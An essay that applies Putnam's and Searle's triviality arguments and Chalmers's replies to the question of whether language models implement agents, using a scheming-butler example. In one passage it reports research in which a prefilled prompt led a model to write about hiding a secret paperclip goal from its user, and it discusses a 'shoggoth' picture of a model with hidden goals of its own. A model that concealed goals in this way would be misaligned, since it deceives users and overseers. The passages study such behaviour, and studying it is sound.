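# Do neural networks contain agents, or can any agent be read into them? Triviality arguments applied to language models

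## What it means to say that a language model contains an agent

A triviality argument, in the philosophy of computation, is an argument that some definition of "running a program" is so loose that nearly every physical system runs nearly every program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made the best-known ones, using rocks and walls as examples, against the idea that a mind is a program. Many researchers say that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain or simulate agents, and some fear what those agents might do. This claim faces a similar problem. With enough freedom in how we interpret a network, we can find an agent in almost any of them, so we learn little about a particular network from being told that it contains one.

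The word "agent" has no settled definition. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) acknowledge this in *The Persona Selection Model* and roughly describe an agent as something that has preferences about future states, reasons about the consequences of its actions, and behaves in ways that bring about the states it prefers. We need to know what happens inside a language model before we can ask whether it contains an agent.

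### How a model produces text

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes the model as a conditional distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far (the context) and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token.

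Most current models compute this distribution with a transformer, a neural network that works in layers. Take the words "The butler closed the door and". The program cuts them into tokens and looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every layer then changes every vector in two steps. The attention step mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that the vector for "closed" can pick up that a butler did the closing. The other step is a small network that works on each vector separately. After dozens of layers, a final multiplication turns the last token's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

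$$P(w_{n+1} = v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The network's activations are the numbers it computes between the lookup and the scores. They change with every input, whereas the weights, billions of numbers that determine what each layer does, stay fixed after training.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Only the draw is random, since the same weights and text produce the same activations, apart from small hardware effects. Only the text carries information from one run to the next, since the program could recompute any stored activations from it. So if a character has the same plan on page two as on page one, the network has to recover that plan from the text.

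Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, they have the network predict a vast body of human writing, token by token, and adjust the weights to make the predictions less wrong. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the style of that writing. A base model can already pass for a chatbot if the developer puts a short script introducing a helpful assistant before the user's question, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further so that the assistant replies the way they want.

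### The rule and the characters

In 2022 an essayist writing as janus proposed calling a language model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, by analogy with physics. People have goals and act in accordance with the laws of physics, but the laws themselves have no goals. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours, is a simpler example. A five-cell pattern called a glider moves across the grid, but the rule that produces this movement is not itself a glider.

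In the same way, the network with its sampling loop is a rule for extending text, and a character is a pattern that the rule carries forward. One set of weights will write a saint, a murderer or the minutes of a parish meeting, depending on the prompt. A simulacrum need not be an agent at all. Shanahan and colleagues draw the line sharply: a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own. They also warn against picturing an actor who has studied one part. At any point the text so far fits many characters, and the model behaves more like an improviser who has not yet settled on one. (Some writers turn this into a formula, with the model as a weighted mixture of characters.)

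Marks and colleagues hold the current version of this view. They treat the assistant as one of the many characters a model learns in pre-training, which post-training then selects and refines. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers likewise argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

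### The scheming butler

Suppose someone gives a model the first pages of a country-house mystery. Lord Ashby plans to sign a new will that cuts out his butler, Crane, and Crane knows about the will and that the solicitor is expected at four. No telephone has rung in the story, but the model writes Crane's next line as "The solicitor telephoned, my lord. He cannot come until Thursday."

People often confuse three claims about this case. The first is that the text *depicts* a schemer, which a reader can check by reading it. The second is that the network *represents* facts about a schemer, meaning that its activations carry information such as "Crane is lying" or "Crane wants the will unsigned" in a form that later layers can use. The third is that the network *implements* a schemer, meaning that its activations carry out the schemer's own computation. Something in them serves as his goal,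 something else serves as his belief about the solicitor, and the two together produce the lie.

A system can produce text that depicts something without representing it. A printing press can print Crane's line, though no part of the press encodes anything about butlers. Shanahan and colleagues give a subtler example for language models, based on the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. The answers read as if the chatbot had an object in mind, and when the user gives up, it names one that fits them all. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it never chose one. The way the model works supports this conclusion, because the activations before the reveal depend only on the text. If they held a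 definite choice and the reply drew on it, nearly all the probability would fall on one object. We can apply the same test to Crane. If he remarks that he has his reasons, we can sample his explanation several times from that point. If he lies for the inheritance in one version and over an old insult to his sister in the next, the earlier text depicted a man with a definite motive although the network had not settled on one.

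Shanahan and colleagues note that the chatbot can easily avoid this by writing its object down in a monologue that the user does not see, so that the choice exists in the hidden text. They take no position on whether characters have any explicit representation inside the network.

A network can also represent a schemer without implementing one. A detective's notebook may record that Crane lies, why he lies and what he will do next, but the notebook does not scheme. Similarly, a network might classify Crane as a deceitful servant and write the sort of line such servants speak in the thousands of novels it trained on, without ever comparing, for Crane, how lying and telling the truth would affect the will. The evidence for representation includes Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, which reports patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Changing such a pattern changes what the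 model writes, so the pattern does more than record a trait as a notebook would. Still, a pattern that makes characters nastier in general could work without the network running any one character's reasoning.

Marks and colleagues print a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's post. David has quietly wanted the post for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues write that producing this story requires modelling the beliefs, intentions and desires of both characters. That may well be right, but they are inferring what happens in the model's activations from the text it produced, and the text alone cannot confirm it.

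Marks and colleagues interpret another case more cautiously. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips, some remarks on keeping this hidden, and a friendly answer to the user. Although this text plainly depicts a schemer, they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would have encouraged the goal. They think the network generated a plausible secret for an AI character to have, since paperclips are the stock example in stories of AI takeover.

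The mismatch can also run the other way, with the text showing a preference even though no character in it can control the outcome. In another experiment, the same researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks: a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and a script for poisoning a city's water, which it does not. The message breaks off just before the result. The model completed it with the side that meant the puzzle 88 percent of the time and with the other side 1 percent of the time. The lean towards preferred tasks persisted across 50 variants, while the base model typically gave about even odds.

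Marks and colleagues describe several pictures of where the agent in a language model might be. In the "shoggoth" picture, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. In the "operating system" picture, the network is a neutral engine and only the characters have goals. The "router" picture lies between these two. In it, post-training builds a crude mechanism that switches characters, for example whenever the user seems bored, and the chatbot as a whole then pursues engagement even though no character cares about it. These are rival claims about what the network implements, but the same polite text is compatible with all of them, and Marks and colleagues do not think the behaviour they survey does much to decide between them.

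### What "simulation" claims

Readers of janus's essay argued over this point in the comments. One critic took "simulator" to describe the inside of the network. On this reading, a simulator predicts a system by learning how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly. The critic saw little reason to think that a network does this when it computes a token. One of the critic's examples was a document that prints a hash followed by the text it was calculated from. A hash is a short code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but cannot, in practice, turn back into it. The writer had the text first, calculated the hash, and then placed the hash before the text. Replaying those steps doesn't help a network that predicts from left to right. The critic also pointed out that a human actor in a period film thinks about many things the character does not, such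 as the period or which scenes will be hard, and expected the same of a network playing a part.

Defenders replied that the essay says almost nothing about internals. In their account, the text evolves by one token at each time step, and the network's inner workings, whatever they are, determine how it evolves. One defender thought it highly unlikely that those workings are themselves a simulation. The critic then asked what one could still predict by calling this a simulation, since almost any system that runs in steps would qualify. The best answer was a rule of thumb for base models, which is to work out what real process most probably produced the text so far and expect what that process would write next. Even its proponent granted that the rule fails when the next words are the answer to a problem too hard for the network.

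The defenders seem to have read the essay correctly, but on their reading it makes a weaker claim than many people want. "The model simulates a scheming butler" means that the text continues as a scheming butler's lines would. This helps in predicting the text, but it does not establish that the network represents the butler, let alone implements him.

### Computation, mapping, implementation

To say what it would take for a language model to implement an agent, we need a definition of implementation, and mathematics does not provide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which has a mathematical theory, from concrete computation in things like computers and brains. The mathematical theory does not cover how the two are related.

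A computation, in the abstract sense, is a set of states with a rule that determines which state follows which, given any input. Crane's scheming is a small example. Its state combines a goal, either *inherit* or *serve*, with a belief, either *the solicitor is coming* or *he is not coming*. If the goal is *inherit* and the belief is *the solicitor is coming*, the next state is *lie*. The other three combinations lead to *tell the truth*.

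A mapping is a rule that assigns states of a computation to states of a system. The states of a network are patterns of activation, so a mapping might assign *inherit* to every pattern in which a certain number is above 0.5, and *serve* to the rest. Researchers call a mapping that re-describes a network's activations in this way an alignment map.

Implementation is the relation between a system and a computation that it runs, or as Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, puts it, the "nexus between abstract computations and physical systems". On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if some mapping keeps the two in step. Leave inputs aside, and write $s$ for a state of the network, $N(s)$ for the state that comes next, $M$ for the rule of the computation and $f$ for the mapping. Then the requirement is that

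$$f(N(s)) = M(f(s))$$

for every state $s$ that the network passes through. One can let the network take a step and then translate, or translate first and let the abstract butler take the step, and the result is the same. Chalmers himself asks for more than this. He requires the causal structure of the system to mirror the formal structure of the computation, and he claims that the requirement keeps implementation from being empty.

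The simple account, though, puts no limit on $f$, which could just be a list. Someone could write down the activation patterns that the network went through while producing Crane's line, and beside each one write the state that the schemer should be in at that moment. The list would satisfy the equation by construction. A list that paired the same patterns with different states would give a loyal butler who had misheard the telephone. If implementing a schemer takes only some mapping, it is unclear what could make it false that a network implements one.

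## Putnam's and Searle's arguments that any object runs any program

Philosophers call this definition of implementation the simple mapping account. It is attractive because, as *Computation in Context* (2024) points out, we already understand structure-preserving maps well, and the account suits many kinds of computational model. But it also seems to imply that buckets, walls and rocks implement computations.

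### A pail of water and a wall

The Australian philosopher Ian Hinckfuss raised an early version of the problem in 1978, using a bucket of water standing in the sun. According to Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation*, the point is that if we sort the water's states suitably, the bucket implements the functional organisation of a human being, which is the whole pattern of how a person's perceptions, thoughts and actions lead to one another. The philosopher William Lycan, who discussed the example in 1981, instead took the idea to be that the water might, by chance, have a human's organisation for a while. Hinckfuss's bucket became a triviality argument because sorting the states to fit requires no luck, whereas Lycan's version would require an astronomical amount.

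Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, asked what makes something a computer. He began with Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine, which rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape under the control of a program. A home computer has voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s, and no tape. Writers on the subject add that water pipes or trained pigeons would do as well. Searle thought this should have worried them, because a computer, on Turing's definition, only needs states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s, and we can assign those to anything. A carburettor, by contrast, has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made from.

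Searle claimed that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall behind him has the same formal structure as WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. He concluded that the wall is running WordStar, and that a big enough wall is running any program, including whatever program the brain runs.

Searle offered no proof, and he changed the wording of his claim. In 1990 he claimed that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. Read literally, this is hardly surprising, since an ordinary office computer implements WordStar. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he extended the claim to *any* sufficiently complex object, and only this version implies that a sufficiently complex wall implements WordStar.

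Jack Copeland later proved the 1992 version for register machines, which are computers whose memory is made of numbered slots. According to Shagrir, the proof relies on letting the slots occupy different parts of the object at different times. Suppose WordStar needs slot 5 to hold a 1 now and a 0 a moment later. We give the name "slot 5" to a part of the wall that is now in the condition labelled 1, and a moment later we give it to another part that is then in the condition labelled 0. If the wall has enough distinguishable parts, we can always find a suitable one. Copeland concluded that the definition of implementation was too weak.

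### Putnam's proof

Putnam's argument challenged a view he had himself proposed in the 1960s, that mental states are states of an automaton. Even then he remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered as a theorem the much stronger claim that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system, such as a rock, is exposed to outside influences. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. The proof deals first with automata that have no inputs or outputs, so each state always leads to the same next state.

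Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the central passages of Putnam's argument and reconstructs it before attacking it. The argument rests on two physical principles. The principle of continuity holds that electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary without jumps. The principle of noncyclical behaviour holds that an ordinary system is in a different maximal state, meaning its complete physical condition, at every moment. Putnam based the second principle on the claim that radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every such system. Chalmers suspects there could be exceptions, because signals from several sources might cancel out. He accepts the principle anyway, since a theorem about every system that never repeats a maximal state would be strong enough.

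An example of Putnam's proof uses a rock between 12:00 and 12:04 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

1. Divide the time into four intervals of a minute each. Collect all the maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection $s_1$. Do the same for the other three minutes to get $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$.
2. Since the rock never repeats a maximal state, the four collections do not overlap. Without this step, one and the same condition of the rock might have to count as both A and B.
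3. Define A as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B as "$s_2$ or $s_4$".
4. Read off what the rock did. It went through $s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4$, and therefore through A, B, A, B, as the automaton's table requires.

Putnam's own example has seven intervals instead of four, and the method works for any number. If the automaton's run is $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_n$, we let the mapping $f$ send each $s_i$ to $q_i$. Write $N$ for the rock's step from one interval to the next and $M$ for the automaton's table. Then

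$$f(N(s_i)) = f(s_{i+1}) = q_{i+1} = M(q_i) = M(f(s_i))$$

for every interval except the last, which has no successor. This is exactly what the simple mapping account demands. An automaton with a million states needs more intervals and a longer list, but no new idea.

Chalmers rejects the objection that "A" changes meaning between 12:00 and 12:02. A is a fixed set of physical conditions, and the times only helped us pick out which conditions belong to it. He also declines to object that "$s_1$ or $s_3$" is an unnatural sort of state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support the objection.

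Putnam wanted more than a row of matching labels. He wanted the rock's being in A to cause it to be in B, and this is where he used continuity. Imagine a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in A at a certain moment, and who also knows the physical conditions at the rock's boundary. The fields inside the rock must join smoothly with those at the boundary, so the being can work out which of the many maximal states in A the rock occupies. With the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times, the being can then calculate that the rock will pass into B. (Chalmers replies that the being has no right to those later conditions, and that a real implementation must also get right the transitions that never happened.)

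### A single run is enough to cause trouble

Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies* defends a claim that is weaker than Putnam's and harder to refute. It starts from a simple machine of Turing's, a wheel that makes a third of a turn each second unless someone applies a brake. A diagram of the machine's states has branches, because the wheel's next position depends on the brake. But if we specify in advance when the brake will be on, the branches disappear and leave a single sequence of states.

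When we fix a program's input, it goes through a single sequence of states, called a trace. So Bishop claims only that every open system goes through the trace of a given program on a given input. Instead of a rock, he uses a counter that ticks up from 1, and maps odd counts to state A and even counts to state B.

Bishop argues against the idea that a computer could be conscious purely because of the program it runs. If running a certain program on a certain input were enough for an experience, the same experience would occur in every open system that went through the same sequence of states, and there would be little conscious "pixies" everywhere. Bishop considers this absurd, so he rejects the idea. A defender could answer that consciousness requires more than this sequence of states, but would then have to say what else it requires.

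### The same construction on an untrained transformer

A language model writing a passage is also a program running on a fixed input, once we fix the prompt and the random draws. Suppose an untrained transformer, whose weights are random, continues "The butler closed the door and" for six tokens, which will be gibberish. We call the full set of activations behind the first token $h_1$, those behind the second $h_2$, and so on.

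Each run of the network processes one more token than the run before it, so its full set of activations contains extra vectors and no two sets can be identical. This guarantees that the patterns differ without relying on a physical principle, so we can label them however we like. The tokens below are invented, and any others would work.

| Token written | Activations | Labels for a schemer | Labels for a night watchman |
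|---|---|---|---|
| gravel | $h_1$ | wants | watches |
| ize | $h_2$ | plans | dozes |
| Tuesday | $h_3$ | acts | watches |
| olm | $h_4$ | wants | dozes |
| seven | $h_5$ | plans | watches |
| under | $h_6$ | acts | dozes |

The schemer's automaton cycles through "wants", "plans" and "acts". We define "wants" as "$h_1$ or $h_4$", "plans" as "$h_2$ or $h_5$", and "acts" as "$h_3$ or $h_6$". On the simple mapping account, the network has implemented an agent that twice wanted something, made a plan and acted on it. It has also implemented a watchman who keeps falling asleep. The text depicts neither, and with random weights we have no reason to think the activations represent anything about people.

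The mapping doesn't help us predict anything either. If the network writes a seventh token, we can't use the list to label $h_7$. We have to look at the schemer's table, see that "wants" comes after "acts", and add $h_7$ to the list under "wants". The sequence of scheming states comes from the table, and the network supplies only a series of distinct patterns to label, which Bishop's counter would also have supplied.

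### The argument against functionalism

Functionalism is the view that what makes a state a belief or a pain is its role, that is, what brings it about and what it brings about in turn. In the computational version, this role is a place in a computation, so anything that runs the right computation has a mind. Putnam and Searle use triviality to reduce this view to absurdity. Neither of them believes that rocks think. Adapted slightly from Shagrir, the argument is:

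1. For any object and any automaton, some mapping matches the object's states to the automaton's.
2. If there is such a mapping, the object implements the automaton.
3. So every object implements every automaton.
4. Implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind.
5. So every object has every mind that an automaton can provide.
6. Rocks do not have minds.
7. So premise 4 is false.

The first premise is slightly stronger than what Putnam proved, because his construction needs a system that never repeats itself and matches only the states that come up in a particular run. Someone could also deny premise 6, as panpsychists might, since they hold that mind is present throughout nature. But many panpsychists would attribute only something very simple to a rock, while step 5 implies that the rock has a mind like yours, along with everyone else's. Step 5 also implies that your brain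 has every possible mind at once.

Step 3 is a problem even without premise 4. A neuroscientist may claim that the brain computes without claiming that computing is enough for thought. But if step 3 is right, the brain computes in the same way as the stomach and the state of Kansas, which are both on Searle's list. Shagrir adds that, although programmers work hard to find faster ways of breaking large numbers into their prime factors, a rock would already be running the slow method and every faster one. Nobody can get an answer out of the rock, so premise 2 is the natural one to doubt.

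### Inputs, outputs and behaviourism

So far the automata have had no inputs or outputs, whereas a person sees, hears and speaks. Putnam recognised that his proof does not automatically extend to systems with inputs and outputs. Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that the outcome depends on what we count as an input. If an input is whatever plays the role of one, we can assign it to some state of the rock, as we did with A and B, and the proof works much as before. If inputs and outputs have to be specific physical things, such as signals from an eye and movements of a hand, the rock does not implement the automaton.

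But if an object does have the right inputs and outputs, then by Putnam's reasoning its insides implement every automaton that could connect them. Its inner organisation can't then distinguish it from a human being, so only its behaviour could. Putnam concluded that functionalism "would imply behaviorism", the view that to have a mind is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists had hoped to improve on behaviourism, because two systems can respond alike and work quite differently inside. One of them might look up each reply in a gigantic table. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, summarises the general charge as a dilemma in which a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

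Language models fall on the behaviourist side of this dilemma, because their inputs and outputs are text. If we require a schemer to output its lie as an English sentence, the untrained transformer no longer qualifies. But every network that writes Crane's line about the solicitor still qualifies as both the schemer and the loyal butler, so calling it a schemer adds nothing to what we could learn by reading its text.

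### Searle's further claim about observers

Putnam's conclusion is about a theory of mind, while Searle's more radical one is about computation itself. Preston separates Searle's conclusion from the argument about the wall. Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, for instance by requiring causal relations among the program's states or a mechanism that someone can program and control. He doesn't think this would help much, because in his view 0s and 1s exist only for someone who assigns them, unlike physical features such as mass.

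Searle compares computers to chairs. We might find objects in nature that are shaped like chairs, but they function as chairs only if someone uses or regards them that way. Similarly, the user of an ordinary computer interprets its physical states as symbols. Searle asks who the user would be if the brain were a computer, and he accuses his opponents of tacitly assuming a little person inside the brain who reads the symbols. He adds that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. We could describe a nail as computing how far to travel into a board from the force of the hammer, but this description wouldn't help us understand hammering.

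If Searle is right, no extra condition on the mapping could make it a plain fact about a network that it implements a schemer. But he grants that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same structure as a text editor's run, just as we could discover a chair-shaped rock. Someone worried about a scheming network could settle for discovering a pattern with a schemer's structure, whatever we call it, provided that few networks have that pattern. Putnam's argument seems to me the bigger obstacle to this approach, because it suggests that such patterns are everywhere.

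### Strong and weak results, and the ways out

A strong triviality result implies that nearly every system implements nearly every computation. Putnam's theorem is the standard example. A weak triviality result implies only that implementation is common or ambiguous. For example, Chalmers accepts that every system implements at least one computation, since even a rock implements an automaton with a single state that never changes.

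A more interesting weak result comes from Shagrir, who describes an electronic gate with two inputs. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If we count anything above 5 volts as a 1 and the rest as a 0, this is an AND gate, which gives a 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count anything above 2.5 volts as a 1, the same device is an OR gate, which gives a 1 when at least one input is 1. For example, inputs of 3 volts and 1 volt might produce 4 volts, which is two 0s giving a 0 on the AND reading and a 1 and a 0 giving a 1 on the OR reading.

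The gate can be read as an AND gate or an OR gate. Both readings hold for every input, and neither depends on a list made afterwards. Shagrir argues that someone could build a large machine from such gates that implements two complex automata at once. If implementing such an automaton were enough for a mind, the machine might have two minds. Chalmers allows that one piece of matter could have more than one mind and isn't much troubled by it. Claims about implementation still have some content, because the two readings don't show that the gate computes every other function too. A network could similarly implement two agents, and we would still have learned something by finding them.

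Most replies to the strong result reject premise 2 and require more than a mapping. In Shagrir's survey, some philosophers require the transitions between physical states to be causal, or to hold in circumstances that never arose. Others restrict which physical states can be grouped together, or appeal to the system's mechanism and purpose. Another group requires the states to represent something. Putnam and Searle could accept that last condition, because they were arguing against the idea that computation can produce a mind without meaning.

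Paul Schweizer instead accepts the result. He keeps the simple mapping account and argues that a reasonable computational theory of mind is compatible with it. In his view, whether an object runs a program is always a matter of interpretation, and the important task is to separate useful interpretations from useless ones. Interpreting an office computer as running WordStar helps someone type a letter, but interpreting the wall that way doesn't. For language models, this approach would mean granting that the untrained transformer implements a schemer, then asking which interpretations of a network as an agent help us predict what it will write next.

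## Counterfactual and causal conditions on running a program

Chalmers rejects premise 2, the step from a matching list of states to a running program. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:04. But a program also determines what happens from other states and with other inputs, so a system that runs it must also behave correctly in those cases. Philosophers call this requirement a counterfactual condition because it concerns what the system would have done if its state or input had been different.

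### What the rock would have done

A rock might go from state A to state B by luck. Chalmers asks for what he calls a strong conditional, meaning that if the system were in A, it would go to B, however it had come to be in A. He compares this with a law of nature. If some unusual circumstance made two masses attract each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, we wouldn't call that the law of gravity.

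Putnam's rock doesn't satisfy strong conditionals even for the transitions it made. A gust of wind at 12:02 could have pushed it into a physical condition that isn't on the list, and Putnam can hardly rule out gusts, since he relied on outside influences to ensure that the rock never repeats itself. The rock also has nothing that corresponds to states the run never visited. Suppose C is one of these states, and the automaton's table has C leading to D. We could label an unused condition of the rock C, but we would have no reason to expect it to lead to a condition we had labeled D.

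Putnam had considered a similar objection and replied that a claim like "if the rock had not been in A, it would not have gone to B" depends on which imaginary situations we count as most similar to the real one, which is hopelessly vague. Chalmers answers that his conditionals cover all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in A, however unlike the real one they are, so they don't involve similarity.

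His revised definition therefore adds two conditions. First, the mapping must give every state of the automaton a physical counterpart. Second, for every transition in the table from a state P to a state Q, being in a physical state that maps to P must cause the system to enter one that maps to Q.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers refutes Putnam's argument and then repairs it by adding a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with many possible positions that stays wherever someone puts it. Neither is hard to find. Chalmers suggests patterns of radioactive decay for the clock and marks on a rock for the dial.

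An automaton models a butler who cycles through wanting, planning and acting. Its state table also includes a rule that if he is ever caught, he confesses and keeps confessing. In the actual run, the dial is at 1 and nobody catches him.

| Clock | Dial at 1 (what happened) | Dial at 2 (what would have happened) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wants | caught |
| 2 | plans | confesses |
| 3 | acts | confesses |
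| 4 | wants | confesses |

We define "wants" as "clock at 1 or 4, with the dial at 1", and define the other states in the same way. Now the rock satisfies the strong conditionals. The clock keeps going in any weather, so the gust of wind would not disrupt the transitions, and if the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone from "caught" to "confesses", as the table requires. An automaton with more unvisited states needs more dial positions. The only remaining problem is that the last row has no successor, which Chalmers solves by letting the clock run for ever. So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

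Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are unsuited to describing minds. Such an automaton has only one sequence of states that ends in a loop, or a few such sequences. A wind-up toy and a videotape of someone's life both have this much structure. But a person would have acted differently if the world had gone differently, and a description that omits this leaves out most of what matters about how people work.

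### Adding inputs and a record of them

An automaton with inputs and outputs has a table that pairs each input and state $(I, S)$ with a next state and an output $(S', O)$. The rock with its clock and dial doesn't implement such an automaton because it does the same thing whatever the input. Relabelling the rock's states doesn't help, because two different histories might leave the rock in the same physical condition when the automaton should be in two different states, and that condition would then need two labels.

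Chalmers keeps different input histories apart by supposing that the system has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a growing list would. For each sequence, we work out on paper which state the automaton would reach, then map the physical state that records the sequence to that automaton state. The dial again supplies physical states for the automaton states that no sequence reaches from the start. Under this mapping, the system makes the right transition for every possible input, including those it never receives.

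A record of inputs can't supply the outputs, so the system must really give the right output after every possible sequence of inputs, which an ordinary rock doesn't do. Functionalism therefore no longer implies that rocks think, but it has nearly turned back into behaviourism, because any two systems that behave alike in all circumstances implement the same automata if they have a dial and a record of their inputs. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives. A second machine tests whether the number is prime, outputting 0 at each step and again at the end, whatever the result. With a dial and a record of inputs added, the first machine implements the second, although it does no arithmetic. By the same reasoning, people who would always behave alike would have the same mind as long as they carried a video camera and a dial.

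The philosopher Ned Block described a machine in 1981 that makes this hard to accept. It holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The table would be enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of only twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But with such a table, the machine could pass for a person in any conversation within that length. Block concludes that it would not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

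Block's machine keeps a record of its inputs by design, since its place in the table depends on everything the other speaker has said. So, under the conditions so far, it seems to implement any automaton with the same conversational behaviour, including one that describes how a person thinks. A finite table eventually runs out, but Chalmers points out that human lives are finite too. The problem doesn't depend on the table's impossible size, because it also arises for the machine that outputs 0, which would fit on a desk.

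Chalmers gives a second argument that leads to behaviourism, and this one doesn't need a video camera. A theorem about finite-state automata says that any two with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simpler one, which we get by merging states that give the same outputs for all later inputs. If the original automaton and the simpler one are both enough to produce a system's behaviour, it seems natural to attribute the system's mind to the simpler one and treat the rest as detail. But then any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mind. To avoid this, one has to say that the extra detail matters, or look for a different kind of automaton.

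### Automata with parts

Chalmers chooses a different kind. Each state of a finite-state automaton is a single item with no internal structure, whereas the states of brains and computers have parts that affect one another. A combinatorial-state automaton has a state made of several components, $[S^1, S^2, \ldots, S^n]$, each with a finite number of possible values. Its rule gives the next value of every component, which may depend on all the components and the input:

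$$S^j_{t+1} = F_j(S^1_t, \ldots, S^n_t, I_t)$$

To implement it, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, with a mapping $f_j$ from the states of region $j$ to the values of component $j$. Write $s^j_t$ for the state of region $j$ at time $t$ and $g$ for the mapping of inputs. Then

$$f_j(s^j_{t+1}) = F_j(f_1(s^1_t), \ldots, f_n(s^n_t), g(i_t))$$

must hold for every combination of component values and inputs, whether or not it ever occurs. The outputs must match in the same way.

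Crane the butler can serve as an example again, with his goal and his belief as two separate components. This time his lie also puts the solicitor off, so that he then believes the solicitor isn't coming. When no letter arrives, the rule is:

| Goal | Belief | Next goal | Next belief | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inherit | coming | inherit | not coming | lie |
| inherit | not coming | inherit | not coming | truth |
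| serve | coming | serve | coming | truth |
| serve | not coming | serve | not coming | truth |

The only other input is a letter announcing the solicitor. It changes the next belief to "coming" in every row and nothing else.

If we divide a rock into a left half for the goal and a right half for the belief, we can label the states each half went through, as Putnam did. But the table also covers combinations that never occurred, such as the left half as it was at 12:00 with the right half as it was at 12:03, and our labelling doesn't make such a combination lead to the right result. Adding a clock to each half wouldn't help, because a clock advances regardless of what is next to it, whereas Crane's next belief depends on his goal. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of components. An automaton with 20 two-valued components has 1,048,576 combinations, and a system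 that runs it has to handle all of them correctly for every input.

Adding a record of inputs to each half fails for the same reason. Suppose the right half is in a condition labelled "coming" and no letter arrives. If its next condition depends only on its own record, that condition will be the same whatever the left half contains. But it would have to count as "not coming" if Crane wants to inherit and as "coming" if he wants to serve.

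The trick works only if each part records the previous contents of every part. Chalmers calculates that a system with three components would triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as large as at the start. He accepts that such a system would meet his definition of an implementation but thinks it shouldn't count as one. To exclude it, he suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the recorded states to be causally relevant to what the system does, but he leaves the details open. Since no such system could exist for more than a moment, he regards this as a gap in the definition rather than a threat to the theory of mind.

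Requiring separate regions rules out many trivial implementations. Without this requirement, we could define "Crane believes the solicitor is coming" and "Crane wants to inherit" each as a long list of physical states of the whole rock. Any system that implemented a four-state automaton with no parts would then also implement the two-part one. But the requirement may be too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, an item can move around while a pointer tracks it, and we still want to say that the computer runs its program. Chalmers suggests that a looser kind of independence could be enough.

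This question matters for neural networks because a transformer's vector can carry information about Crane's goal and his belief as two patterns spread over the same few thousand numbers, with no region reserved for either. Under the region rule, the network doesn't implement the two-part butler, however accurately it represents him. If we let patterns count as parts, we have to decide which patterns are allowed, and we regain some of Putnam's freedom to choose how physical states map to computational ones.

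### Automata without inputs again

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs still have trivial implementations, much like the ones they were meant to exclude. This would matter to Chalmers, who wants to use such automata for someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. This person can still have a mind despite seeming to have no inputs or outputs, and the automaton would describe their thinking through the way parts of the brain affect one another.

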